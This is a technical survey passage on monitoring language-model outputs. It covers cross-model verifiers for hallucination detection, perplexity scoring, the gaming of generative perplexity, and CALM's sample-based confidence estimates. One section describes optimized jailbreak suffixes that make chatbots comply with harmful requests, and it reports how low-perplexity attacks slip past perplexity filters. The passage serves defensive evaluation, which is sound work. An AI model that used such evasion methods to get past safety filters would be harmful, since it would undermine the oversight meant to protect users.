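If the verifier always gave the correct answer and the classifier's probabilities were accurate, one minus this distance would be the probability that the generator's answer is correct. With a real verifier, it is only an approximation.

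In one example, the question was who originally sang "Fool (If You Think It's Over)". Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered Elkie Brooks nine times and Chris Rea, the correct answer, once. The verifier, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, answered Chris Rea all ten times. The distance among Llama's own answers was only 0.183, but the distance between the two models' answers was 0.922. Adding a verifier raised the estimated limit across the datasets, even when the verifier was weaker than the generator.

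### Calling the verifier only in doubtful cases

Using a 70-billion-parameter verifier for a 7-billion-parameter generator adds about ten times the computation of the self-consistency check. Xue and colleagues reduce this computation by setting two thresholds on the distance among the generator's answers. The monitor accepts the answer if the distance is below the lower threshold and flags a hallucination if it is above the upper one. It samples answers from the verifier only when the distance falls between the thresholds, then decides by the distance between the two models' answers. The operator needs labelled questions to set the thresholds.

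They tested this rule on SQuAD, TriviaQA and Natural Questions with five models, forming 20 generator-verifier pairs. GPT-4 labelled the answers. The validation and test sets had 400 questions each. The table shows average results with Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the verifier.

| Dataset | Largest AUROC gain over self-consistency | Questions sent to the verifier for 70% of the gain | For 95% of the gain |
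|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.10 | 48.5% | 86.5% |
| TriviaQA | 0.10 | 43.0% | 78.5% |
| Natural Questions | 0.07 | 39.5% | 72.0% |

Keeping 95% of the gain therefore saves only 13.5% to 28% of the verifier calls. With the 7-billion-parameter generator, sending 72% of questions to the verifier would still add about seven times the computation of the self-consistency check. An operator who accepts 70% of the gain can avoid more than half of the calls.

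More calls didn't always help. When Llama-2-13b-chat checked the much stronger Llama-3-70B-Instruct, detection was best at an intermediate number of calls. Beyond that point, the verifier's mistakes probably outweighed the information it added.

In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) point out that the rule also has a more serious weakness. It accepts the most consistent answers without checking them, so it never calls the verifier for an error that all ten answers repeat. In the song example, it would call Mixtral only if the lower threshold were 0.183 or less. A generator that always returns the same output would never trigger a call.

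Hamidieh and colleagues compare models on every question instead. They sample two answers from each of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the total is still ten. Their main score is the average dissimilarity between the generator's answers and those of the other models. Subtracting the generator's internal disagreement leaves the part due to differences between models, which would be about 0.74 in the song example. Among the 5% of answers with the least internal disagreement, this difference was significantly higher for incorrect answers than for correct ones.

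The main score's average AUROC was higher than self-consistency's on each of the ten datasets. The largest gain was 0.15, on HotpotQA. When the system abstained on the most doubtful fifth of those questions, accuracy on the rest was 69.2%, compared with 66.2% for self-consistency. On the short factual questions of SimpleQA, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

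When a question has more than one good answer, several models can give different answers without any of them being wrong, just as one model can when asked repeatedly. False alarms also occur when the models have learned different facts, because a correct answer then conflicts with the other models' mistakes.

### Judges, entailment checkers and consistency on the same answers

Bouchard and Chauhan compared judges with consistency scores and token probabilities on 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. The table shows how well the best method of each type identified correct answers from Gemini 1.0 Pro, measured by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

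| Dataset | Repeated answers | Token probabilities | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA, commonsense multiple choice | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| AI2-ARC, science multiple choice | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| NQ-Open, short factual answers | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| PopQA, short factual answers | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| GSM8K, mathematics | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| SVAMP, mathematics | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.60 |

The judges came last on every dataset. On SVAMP, the best judge had an AUROC of 0.51, close to chance, while the best consistency score had 0.88. A likely reason is that the judges had to reply with only a verdict and couldn't work through the arithmetic first. The comparison also favoured consistency somewhat, since the table shows the best of six consistency scores but only the best of two judges. Both judges, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, are far weaker than current models, so the results don't show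 how well a 2026 model with reasoning would do.

Cherif's comparison covers 600 answers from four small models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, and includes an entailment checker. The checker's AUROC ranged from 0.333 to 0.773, depending on the model and dataset. Asking the model to rate its own claims had an AUROC of 0.688, and self-consistency had one of 0.638. The external judge gave nearly the same score to every answer and was almost useless.

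This is weak evidence against judges and entailment checkers. The entailment checker's highest and lowest AUROCs both come from TruthfulQA, where 93% of the answers were hallucinations. Each model gave only three or four correct answers on average, so each AUROC is very noisy. Three methods, including the judge, also scored correct answers as slightly riskier than false ones. Cherif reversed their scores after seeing this, which an operator without labelled answers wouldn't know to do.

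### Verifiers on text from other generators

A verifier takes the same input format whatever type of model generated the text, but a new type of generator can make different errors. Many entailment classifiers were trained on human-written sentence pairs, and specialized hallucination checkers were mostly trained on the outputs of token-based models. Neither kind of training data is likely to include many of the broken sentences that a diffusion model can produce.

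The closest test is *Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026), which compared two masked diffusion models with similar token-based models. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the outputs, using reference evidence for the factual tasks. To check its judgments, three people labelled a sample. Gemini's judgments matched the majority label for 88% of short factual answers, 84% of claims from longer texts and 91% of replies about invented entities.

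These figures suggest that a capable judge with evidence works reasonably well, but they combine both types of generator. They don't rule out agreement of only 76% on diffusion text, which would be the result if half of the 100 short answers came from diffusion models and all 12 disagreements were among them.

Guo and Tan also found errors specific to diffusion models. Some outputs stop too early, some contain repeated fragments or blanks, and some switch to an unrelated topic. One answer about the common name of a mushroom goes on to explain how to find the area of a triangle. An entailment checker could flag the added topic as unsupported, but it would have no claim to check in another answer that ends at "had a crew of".

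Cut-off text can even raise the score a verifier gives. Dream-7B-Instruct, a diffusion model, refused or left blank nearly all prompts for long texts and made only 23 claims in total. Most were correct, so its average share of supported claims was 0.95, compared with 0.39 for a similar token-based model that made 13,281 claims. One output broke off after naming a station's designer and still counted as fully supported. Guo and Tan attribute part of this behaviour to the model's later training, so it isn't typical of all diffusion models. An operator would still need a separate check for incomplete answers.

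Nobody appears to have published a test of entailment checkers on diffusion text, or of any verifier on text from embedding-space diffusion or vector-by-vector models. Verifiers can run on these outputs, but they may not keep their accuracy.

### Errors that the verifier shares

A verifier can't expose an error that it shares with the generator. Suppose a generator consistently gives false answers to 100 questions, and the verifier gives the same false answers to 40 of them. Comparing the two models' answers can then reveal at most 60 of the errors, however many answers the monitor samples.

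Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. The rate was substantially higher between accurate models, and between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. A more accurate verifier makes fewer errors, but its errors are more likely to match those of a strong generator.

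Switching to a different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster graders. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even at high effort. A cascade, in which one kind of judge handles some cases and passes the rest to the other, brought only small gains. The study graded work against rubrics and didn't test hallucination detection, but a two-stage monitor faces the same difficulty if its errors are confident.

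Adding more judges also has limited value. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The usual formula for $n$ equally correlated judges with correlation $\rho$ gives the same result:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

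At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 4.8 independent ones.

One way to reduce the problem is to choose verifiers from different developers, as Hamidieh and colleagues did. They acknowledge that their method can still underestimate uncertainty if the models learned from similar data. Giving the verifier a source document probably helps more, because the verifier can compare the answer with the text instead of relying on what it learned in training. However, it may still misread the source in the same way as the generator.

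Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that judges share. An operator could have people check a random sample of the answers that the generator and verifier agree on. If 10 of 200 such answers are false, the monitor misses errors in about 5% of the answers it accepts, with a 95% margin of error of roughly three percentage points.

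## Scoring text with a second language model's perplexity

A second language model can also score a finished text without judging whether it is correct. The monitor passes the text through a fixed token-based model, called the scorer, and reads the probability that the scorer gives to each token. For a text $x$ of $T$ tokens and a scorer $R$, reference-model perplexity is:

$$\mathrm{PPL}_R(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln R(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

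The method uses the ordinary perplexity formula with the scorer's probabilities, so the generator can be of any type. It also takes little compute, because the scorer processes the whole text in one pass and can be much smaller than the generator.

### Perplexity filters for odd prompts

The method became popular in 2023 for screening prompts. Researchers had found that an optimizer could build a suffix of about 20 tokens, a jumble of word fragments and punctuation, that often made a chatbot comply with a harmful request. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, scored about 1,400 prompts with such suffixes using GPT-2, a small open model. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. The rest were above 200, except some that still ended in the exclamation marks the optimizer started from.

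Alon and Kamfonas used a separate scorer, so they never needed the probabilities of the chatbot under attack. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a "self-perplexity filter" on five open chat models. They give separate results for each model, which suggests that each one scored its own prompts. Later work sometimes assumes that a model has to score its own prompts. For example, *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested a perplexity filter only on Llama-3-8B, on the grounds that the filter needs the model's internal states, although a filter with a separate scorer does not need them.

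Jain and colleagues set their limit at the highest perplexity among harmful requests without a suffix. At most 1% of the optimized attacks on any model stayed under it. They also tried a windowed filter, which splits the prompt into chunks of ten tokens and flags the prompt if any chunk is over the limit. Windows help because a suffix raises the perplexity of a long prompt less than that of a short one. Suppose the 20 suffix tokens have an average negative log-probability of 10 nats and all other tokens average 3. In a 40-token prompt, the perplexity is about 665. In a 500-token prompt, it is only 27, compared with 20 for ordinary text of the same length.

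### False alarms and missed attacks

Both filters also flagged many harmless prompts. The plain filter flagged 3% to 11% of everyday instructions, depending on the model, and the windowed filter flagged 2% to 16%. Jain and colleagues considered these rates too high for a filter that rejects prompts outright, but thought the filters could still be used to select prompts for further checks.

Alon and Kamfonas scored about 175,000 ordinary prompts, and some had perplexities ten times those of the attacks. The high scores mostly came from single words and short phrases, especially ones with code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. Since the attacks were long, they trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. Its F2 score, a version of F1 that gives recall more weight, was 94.2%, compared with 87.2% for a perplexity limit of 1,000. However, the classifier missed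 all 23 human-written attacks in the test set because they were in ordinary English.

Later tests found the same weaknesses. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text but poorly against one that produces readable text. It also says that code, web addresses and mathematics could cause false alarms. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), a perplexity filter handled 88% of harmless prompts correctly, compared with 98% for LlamaGuard, a model trained to recognize unsafe content.

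Attackers can also optimize for low perplexity. When Jain and colleagues added this goal to the attack, a ten-token suffix succeeded 52% of the time, and 32% of such attacks passed the windowed filter.

### Generative perplexity

Developers of text diffusion models use the same score to compare them. The probability a diffusion model assigns to its own text is impractical to compute, so developers sample many texts without a prompt and score them with a fixed model, usually GPT-2 Large. This score is called generative perplexity, and lower values are meant to indicate better text. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) notes that lower values correlate with text that seems more fluent to readers.

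*LangFlow* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports generative perplexity as a headline result for its embedding-space model. The model scored 36.5 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and 92.3 on LM1B, a collection of news sentences.

Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026) explain in *Generative Frontiers* that GPT-2 suits OpenWebText because that dataset is a public replica of the one OpenAI used to train GPT-2. LM1B is less suitable because its creators shuffled the sentences. Even real LM1B text jumps between topics, so it can't be used to test whether a generator stays coherent beyond one sentence.

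### Why a generator with no variety scores best

Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, show why a low value doesn't have to mean good text. Let $G(x)$ be the probability that the generator emits text $x$, and $R(x)$ the probability that the scorer assigns to it. If all texts have $L$ tokens, generative perplexity is $\exp(H_\times/L)$, where the cross-entropy $H_\times$ is the average of $-\ln R(x)$ over the generator's outputs. Adding and subtracting $\ln G(x)$ splits it into two terms:

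$$H_\times(G,R) = -\sum_x G(x)\ln R(x) = \underbrace{-\sum_x G(x)\ln G(x)}_{H(G)} + \underbrace{\sum_x G(x)\ln\frac{G(x)}{R(x)}}_{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\|R)}$$

The first term is the generator's entropy, which measures how varied its texts are. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the generator's distribution is from the scorer's. Pynadath and colleagues had published the same decomposition earlier in the year.

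Ordinary validation perplexity measures how well a model predicts real text. Its logarithm is the entropy of that text, which is the same for every model in the comparison, plus a term for how far the model's distribution is from the text's. Generative perplexity uses a second model to score the text a generator produces, so the entropy term depends on the generator, which can lower its score by producing less varied text.

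For example, suppose a scorer gives the only three possible texts, each one token long, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A generator with the same probabilities has a divergence of 0 and an entropy of 1.03 nats, so its generative perplexity is 2.8. A generator that always emits the first text has an entropy of 0 and a divergence of 0.69, which gives a better (lower) score of 2.0. In general, no generator can beat one that always emits the scorer's most probable text, because an average of $-\ln R(x)$ can't be lower than its smallest value.

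Smaller losses of variety also lower generative perplexity, which falls by about 10% if entropy drops by 0.1 nats per token and the divergence stays the same. Pynadath and colleagues reversed the ranking of three diffusion models with modest changes in temperature. They recommend testing each generator at many temperatures and comparing generators at equal entropy.

The entropy of a generator's output is hard to measure. A benchmark might have 1,024 long texts, nearly all different, which is far too few to estimate the entropy of everything the generator could write. Developers therefore report unigram entropy, computed from how often each token occurs within one text. A text that uses 400 different tokens equally often has a unigram entropy of ln 400, or 5.99 nats. This value stays the same if the tokens are reordered, or if the generator produces that same text every time.

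### Four samplers that produce nonsense

Franca and Tong built four samplers that exploit these gaps. They used only token and phrase counts from the training data, without training a model or querying the scorer.

- Top-k draws each token independently from the k most frequent tokens.
- Mirror-k fills half the text with independent draws from the k most frequent tokens, then copies that half into the other.
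- Periodic-k lists the k most frequent tokens in order of frequency and repeats the list until the text is full, so every output is identical.
- Phrase bank-m strings together five-token phrases drawn at random from the m most frequent ones.

The table compares them with real OpenWebText and several trained models. Plaid and CoBit-M are continuous diffusion models, and MDLM is a masked diffusion model. MAUVE compares a collection of generated texts with real ones using GPT-2's internal features, and 1 is a perfect match. Energy distance makes the same comparison with hand-designed features of entities and discourse, and 0 is a perfect match. The last column is a rating based on which of two texts the language model Nemotron-3-Ultra preferred.

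| Source | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy | MAUVE | Energy distance | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 1.000 | 0.00 | 2553 |
| CoBit-M | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.307 | 2.39 | 1691 |
| Plaid | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.896 | 0.43 | 2026 |
| Token-based baseline | 35.3 | 5.58 | 0.925 | 0.41 | 1681 |
| MDLM | 110.5 | 5.64 | 0.827 | 0.81 | 1505 |
| Periodic-400 | 19.6 | 5.93 | 0.004 | 28.60 | 679 |
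| Mirror-5000 | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.006 | 11.19 | 727 |
| Phrase bank-5000 | 60.7 | 4.63 | 0.010 | 8.67 | 1294 |
| Top-64 | 99.9 | 3.78 | 0.004 | 84.27 | 709 |

Periodic-400 begins with a comma, "the", a full stop, "to" and "of", and continues similarly, but its generative perplexity was lower than that of every trained model except CoBit-M. On LM1B, Periodic-64 scored 29.4, compared with 56.9 for real text and 72.1 for the best trained model.

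The likely reason is that the scorer can predict each repeat from the earlier copy. A text of 1,024 tokens contains the 400-token list about two and a half times. If the repeats were perfectly predictable, an average of 7.6 nats per token on the first pass would give a perplexity of 19.6. Shorter lists have even lower perplexities. Periodic samplers with unigram entropies in the range of the trained models had generative perplexities between 4.7 and 7.1, far below that of real text.

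The other samplers are less convincing as attacks on both measures together. Phrase bank-5000 and Top-64 have much lower unigram entropy than any trained model in the comparison, so a minimum entropy would exclude them, though Mirror-5000 would still pass.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Open CDLM*, got similar results with real passages. Their 512 OpenWebText passages had a generative perplexity of 15.14. Replacing them with 512 copies of one carefully chosen passage lowered it to 6.43 and raised the unigram entropy from 5.44 to 5.74. They also prove that for any collection of equally long texts, some generator that uses at most three of them has exactly the same two scores, so sampling more texts wouldn't reveal the difference.

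### How other metrics ranked the same texts

MAUVE and energy distance clearly separated the four samplers from the trained models. Three of the four language-model judges also ranked the samplers below every trained model. The fourth, MiniMax-M3, often rated both texts in a pair as poor, so its ratings hardly distinguished good generators from bad ones.

Some metrics that compare collections were less reliable. On LM1B, Mirror-5000 scored closer to real text than every trained model except LangFlow on one of them, maximum mean discrepancy computed on short character sequences. Mirror uses common words in roughly the right proportions, and short character sequences contain little information about whether the words form sentences.

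Generative perplexity also misranked trained models. CoBit-M had the lowest generative perplexity of the 12 trained generators on OpenWebText but the worst average rank on six metrics that compare collections of text. Its outputs were unusually similar to each other. More sampling steps lowered its generative perplexity further but worsened its energy distance.

Franca and Tong also tried to fix the score. They measured the entropy of the token at each position across texts, and divided generative perplexity by the exponential of that entropy. This removed Periodic's advantage, since its tokens never vary across texts, but Mirror then scored better than every trained diffusion model. They now recommend reporting several metrics, including a judge's ratings, measures of variety and comparisons with real text.

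### From ranking generators to flagging one output

A monitor checks whether a single output needs attention, so it uses the perplexity of that text, whereas a benchmark uses an average over the generator's distribution. Temperature's effect on rankings matters less for a monitor because the operator can set the perplexity threshold using outputs from the same generator at the same settings.

A monitor that flags only high perplexity would miss an output that keeps repeating itself, because repetition within a text can lower perplexity. When Jiang and colleagues made each of their texts repeat its own opening passage, generative perplexity fell from 15.14 to 4.63. Guo and Tan found repeated fragments in diffusion outputs, so such misses could well happen in practice. An operator can also flag unusually low perplexity or count repeated four-token sequences.

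Perplexity can also miss abrupt changes of topic. When Jiang and colleagues joined unrelated fragments of predictable text, the perplexity was 11.51, below that of real text. Suppose a 1,024-token text contains three such joins, and each adds 9 nats at a single token. The perplexity of the whole text rises by less than 3%, but that of a ten-token window containing one join rises about 2.5-fold. A windowed score should therefore detect joins better, though it has more chances to raise a false alarm.

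Like a verifier, a perplexity monitor needs a separate check for incomplete answers, because perplexity covers only the tokens in the output and is undefined when the output is blank.

A monitor that scores outputs one at a time also can't detect a generator that gives every user the same fluent passage. Including the prompt in the scoring model's input helps if the passage doesn't fit the question. Otherwise, the operator has to compare outputs with each other.

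The metrics that exposed the four samplers can't simply replace perplexity in a monitor. MAUVE and energy distance need a collection of texts and can still miss rare failures. Jiang and colleagues show this for the squared discrepancy they use to compare collections. If 1% of outputs come from a faulty source and the rest match real text, the discrepancy is one ten-thousandth of what it would be if all outputs were faulty. A language-model judge can score a single output, but that makes it a verifier.

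Using perplexity to choose an answer is also risky. A system that generates ten answers and delivers the one with the lowest perplexity favours predictable and repetitive text. Ranking models by generative perplexity has a similar bias.

### Familiar wording and true statements

Reference-model perplexity, like the generator's own, depends on how familiar the wording is, not on whether the statement is true. The fluent myth "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon" should get a much lower perplexity than the clumsy but true "From Moon, Great Wall of China eye not can see".

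A typo can raise perplexity far more than reversing a sentence's meaning does. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports GPT-2 perplexities of 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd".

The score also doesn't measure the generator's confidence. If one generator produces a sentence in 99% of its samples and another produces it in 1%, the sentence has the same reference-model perplexity in both cases. The score therefore can't replace the generator's own perplexity as a sign of uncertainty, even though both are calculated with the same formula.

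Perplexity can be a better indicator of correctness when the scorer also sees the question. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) defines such a score, called cross-model perplexity. A second model reads the prompt and the answer, and the formula averages over the answer's tokens only. If the answer is a single name, the score depends mainly on how likely the second model would be to give that name. The score is therefore a low-compute way to check whether two models agree, but it misses errors that both models share. In a long answer, the wording again affects the score more than the facts do.

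Comparing two versions of a text also reduces the effect of wording. In *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025), a model scored an original scientific abstract and an altered one, and the version with the lower perplexity counted as its choice. Since the two versions share most of their wording, the difference in perplexity depends more on the altered content. A monitor with only one finished answer can't make this comparison. With repeated samples, it could compare answers that differ only in a date, but the result would still depend on what the scoring model had learned.

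### Choice of scorer, domain and text length

A perplexity limit is valid only for the scorer used to set it. Jain and colleagues set limits for Vicuna and Falcon by the same rule, but Vicuna's plain filter flagged four times as many everyday instructions as Falcon's. A larger scorer may give a low probability to more false claims, but it may also give a high probability to common myths.

Results can differ even on the same dataset. Franca and Tong measured LangFlow's generative perplexity at 37.0 on OpenWebText, close to the developers' figure, but at 117.7 on LM1B, where Chen and colleagues had reported 92.3. Differences in sampling settings or text preparation could explain the gap. An operator who changes either should probably set the limit again.

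The domain also has a large effect on perplexity. With GPT-2 Large as the scorer, real LM1B text has more than three times the perplexity of real OpenWebText. A limit of 40 might look generous for web pages, but it would be below the average for LM1B. Code and mathematics may need their own limits, or a scorer trained on similar material, because otherwise a coding assistant's ordinary answers could set off the alarm.

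Short texts tend to score higher because the first tokens have little context and there are few later tokens to bring the average down. "This film is good" has about eight times the perplexity of the OpenWebText passages, although the two scores come from different sizes of GPT-2. An operator can set separate limits for different lengths, or include the prompt as context and score only the answer. In a very long text, a short odd passage has little effect on the average, and GPT-2 can process only 1,024 tokens at a time. Scoring the text in overlapping windows helps with both problems, as long as the operator sets the limit using windows of the same size.

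## CALM: a generator that can be sampled but not scored

CALM, a model from Tencent's WeChat AI that generates text one vector at a time, can't provide the probabilities that would measure its confidence. Perplexity under a reference model doesn't measure that confidence either. But CALM can produce any number of continuations of the same text, so a monitor can sample several and count how many match.

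### How CALM writes four tokens at a time

Shao and colleagues train CALM in two stages. They first train an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder network that compresses data and a decoder network that restores it. In the main version, the encoder turns a chunk of four tokens into a vector of 128 numbers, from which the decoder recovers more than 99.9% of the tokens. The autoencoder processes each chunk without the surrounding text. Shao and colleagues have released the autoencoder's weights.

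The second stage trains the model that writes. Each step of writing works as follows:

1. A small network merges the embeddings of the previous four tokens into a single input.
2. A Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, combines this input with the earlier chunks and outputs a hidden state.
3. A generative head takes the hidden state and a vector of random noise, and outputs the vector for the next chunk.
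4. The decoder turns that vector into four tokens by picking the token with the highest logit at each position.

The four new tokens then become the input to the next step. Shao and colleagues also tried feeding the vector back directly, but the model performed clearly worse.

All the randomness comes from the noise in the third step. If the hidden state stays the same, new noise gives a new draw of the next chunk. The head has only about 10% of the model's parameters, so redrawing a chunk takes much less computation than running the whole model again.

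### Training with samples alone

An ordinary language model learns by raising the probability of the real next token. CALM's head doesn't output probabilities, so Shao and colleagues train it with the energy score, which compares samples.

The energy score is a scoring rule, a formula that grades a probabilistic forecast once the outcome is known. A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the true distribution achieves the best expected score. A forecaster then can't gain by exaggerating its confidence or by hedging. Written as a loss, where lower is better, the energy score for a model distribution $P$ and a real outcome $y$ is:

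$$L(P,y) = 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-y\rVert - \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x'-x''\rVert$$

Here $x$, $x'$ and $x''$ are independent draws from the model. The first term is small when the draws are close to the real outcome. The second rewards draws that differ from each other, so the model can't do well by always producing the same vector.

Suppose the outcome is a number that is 0 half the time and 10 the other half. A model that always outputs 5 is at a distance of 5 from every outcome and its draws never differ, so its loss is 2 × 5 − 0 = 10. A model that always outputs 0 also has an average loss of 10. A model that outputs 0 and 10 equally often has the same average distance from the outcome, but two of its draws are 5 apart on average, so its loss is 10 − 5 = 5, the lowest possible.

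Both terms are average distances, so training only requires drawing samples and measuring how far apart they are. At each step, Shao and colleagues draw eight vectors from the head and 100 encodings of the real next chunk. The encodings differ because the encoder outputs a normal distribution for each chunk instead of a single vector. They average the 800 distances between the two sets, double the result and subtract the average distance over the 28 pairs of head vectors.

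The kind of distance matters. With squared distances, the model that always outputs 5 and the model that matches the true distribution both have a loss of 50 in the example, so training doesn't favor either one. When Shao and colleagues tried squared distances in CALM, its score on their main quality measure fell to zero.

The method comes from image generation. Shao, Meng and Zhou (2025) used the same loss in *Continuous Visual Autoregressive Generation via Score Maximization* to train a model that generates images vector by vector.

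### What the decoder's logits measure

CALM's decoder computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary at each of the four positions. A softmax would turn these into numbers that look like ordinary token probabilities, and an operator could even compute a perplexity from them. However, they only show how clearly a particular vector decodes into particular tokens. The probability of the text depends on how often the head produces vectors that decode into it. With $h$ as the hidden state, $z$ as a vector drawn from the head and $g$ as the decoder, the probability of a chunk $x$ is:

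$$P(x \mid h) = \Pr\big(g(z) = x \mid h\big)$$

Suppose 60% of the head's vectors decode into a chunk containing the year 1932 and 40% into one containing 1930. The decoder may be almost certain of its tokens in both cases, because each vector clearly encodes one year. The model's uncertainty is in which vector the head produces, and the decoder processes only one vector at a time.

*What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (Du and Ma, 2026) measured the decoder's logits in CALM-M, a released version with 371 million parameters. The mean gap between the two highest logits was 15.68 on vectors encoded from real text and 4.54 on vectors from the generative head. Under a softmax, even a gap of 4.54 makes the top token about 94 times as likely as the runner-up, so a perplexity computed from these logits would probably make the model look far more certain than it is.

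A small gap could still be a useful sign that a vector doesn't clearly stand for any chunk. Du and Ma didn't test this. They compared vectors for a single step after real text and didn't check whether the decoded text was true.

The same distinction applies to some newer models whose decoders output proper token distributions. *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) and *AURORA-LM* (2026) both describe a generator that first produces continuous vectors for a text and then decodes them. The probability of the text is an average of the decoder's probability over all the vectors that the generator could have produced:

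$$p(x) = \int p(x \mid z)\,p(z)\,dz$$

The decoder's probability for one generated $z$ is one of the values that this integral averages, so it can be close to 1 even when the average is tiny.

### BrierLM: scoring a model against known text

CALM's developers needed a way to compare it with ordinary language models. Perplexity was unavailable, and the size of the energy loss depends on the autoencoder's vector space, so it can't be compared between models. They turned to the Brier score, a strictly proper rule that dates from 1950 and was first used to check weather forecasts. In the version where higher is better, a model distribution $P$ receives this score when the real continuation is $y$:

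$$\mathrm{Brier}(P,y) = 2P(y) - \sum_x P(x)^2$$

The first term rewards a high probability for the real continuation, and the second penalizes a model for concentrating its probability on a few continuations. The penalty is necessary because accuracy alone can favour an overconfident model. If the three possible continuations occur 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, a model that always outputs the first is right 60% of the time, while one that matches the true frequencies is right only 46% of the time (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01). With the penalty, the model that matches the frequencies has the higher expected Brier score, 2 × 0.46 − 0.46 = 0.46, compared with 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.20 for the overconfident one.

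The formula contains probabilities that CALM can't compute, but two independent draws, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are enough to estimate it. Let $I(\cdot)$ be 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Each draw equals $y$ with probability $P(y)$, so the expected value of $I(x_1=y)+I(x_2=y)$ is $2P(y)$. Both draws equal a particular continuation $x$ with probability $P(x)^2$. Adding this up over all continuations gives the probability that the draws match, so the expected value of $I(x_1=x_2)$ is $\sum_x P(x)^2$. The estimate is therefore:

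$$\widehat{\mathrm{Brier}} = I(x_1=y)+I(x_2=y)-I(x_1=x_2)$$

The estimate equals 1 if at least one draw matches the real text, −1 if the draws match each other but not the real text, and 0 if the two draws and the real text all differ. A single estimate gives very little information, but the average over many positions converges on the model's true score.

BrierLM is 100 times the geometric mean of four of these averages, one each for sequences of one, two, three and four tokens. A sequence counts as a match only if every token is the same. For one small CALM model, the four averages were 21.81, 6.88, 2.59 and 1.25 on the 100-point scale, which gives a BrierLM of 4.70.

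To check BrierLM, Shao and colleagues computed it and cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, for several ordinary token-based Transformers throughout training. In the pooled results, the two measures had a Pearson correlation of −0.966 and a Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings, of −0.991. The correlations are negative because a better model has a higher BrierLM and a lower cross-entropy.

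BrierLM therefore ranks these models almost exactly as perplexity would. But the comparison includes early checkpoints, which are much worse than later ones, and a wide range of quality makes a high correlation easier to achieve. The comparison also can't include CALM, which has no cross-entropy.

By this measure, CALM-M scored 5.72 on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, while a Transformer with 281 million parameters scored 6.05. CALM-M took 44% less computation to train and 34% less to run.

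BrierLM could also replace generative perplexity for some diffusion models. *Beyond Single Tokens* (2026) reports that the generative perplexity of discrete diffusion models keeps improving as the sampling temperature falls. BrierLM should be less prone to this because it penalizes samples that match each other, and matches become more common as variety shrinks.

### The collision rate as a sign of confidence

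BrierLM evaluates a model on text whose real continuation $y$ is known. When a user asks a question, there is no $y$, so a monitor can compute only the $I(x_1=x_2)$ term of the estimate. Its average over many pairs of draws is the collision rate, which estimates the probability that two independent draws match. BrierLM's correlation with cross-entropy therefore doesn't show that the collision rate can find false answers. That correlation is across whole models on known text, whereas a monitor has to distinguish between individual answers from one model.

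The monitor should compare decoded tokens, because two continuous vectors almost never match exactly. The autoencoder tolerates some noise, so vectors can differ considerably and still decode to the same chunk.

Suppose a monitor keeps the hidden state, draws the next chunk eight times, and gets one chunk five times, another twice and a third once. Eight draws form 28 pairs. The first chunk accounts for ten matching pairs and the second for one, so the collision rate is 11/28, or 0.39. For $m$ draws in which chunk $x$ appears $c_x$ times, the formula is:

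$$\hat C = \frac{\sum_x c_x(c_x-1)}{m(m-1)}$$

Adding up the squares of the observed shares instead gives (25 + 4 + 1)/64, or 0.47. This method overestimates on average because it also compares each of the eight draws with itself, which always produces a match. If all eight draws differed, the squared shares would still add up to 0.125, while the pair count would correctly give 0.

The probability of the most likely chunk must also lie between the collision probability and its square root. If the true collision probability were 0.39, the most likely chunk would have a probability between 0.39 and 0.63. With only eight draws, though, the estimate is rough. For three chunks with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the true collision probability is 0.46 and the estimate's standard error is about 0.15.

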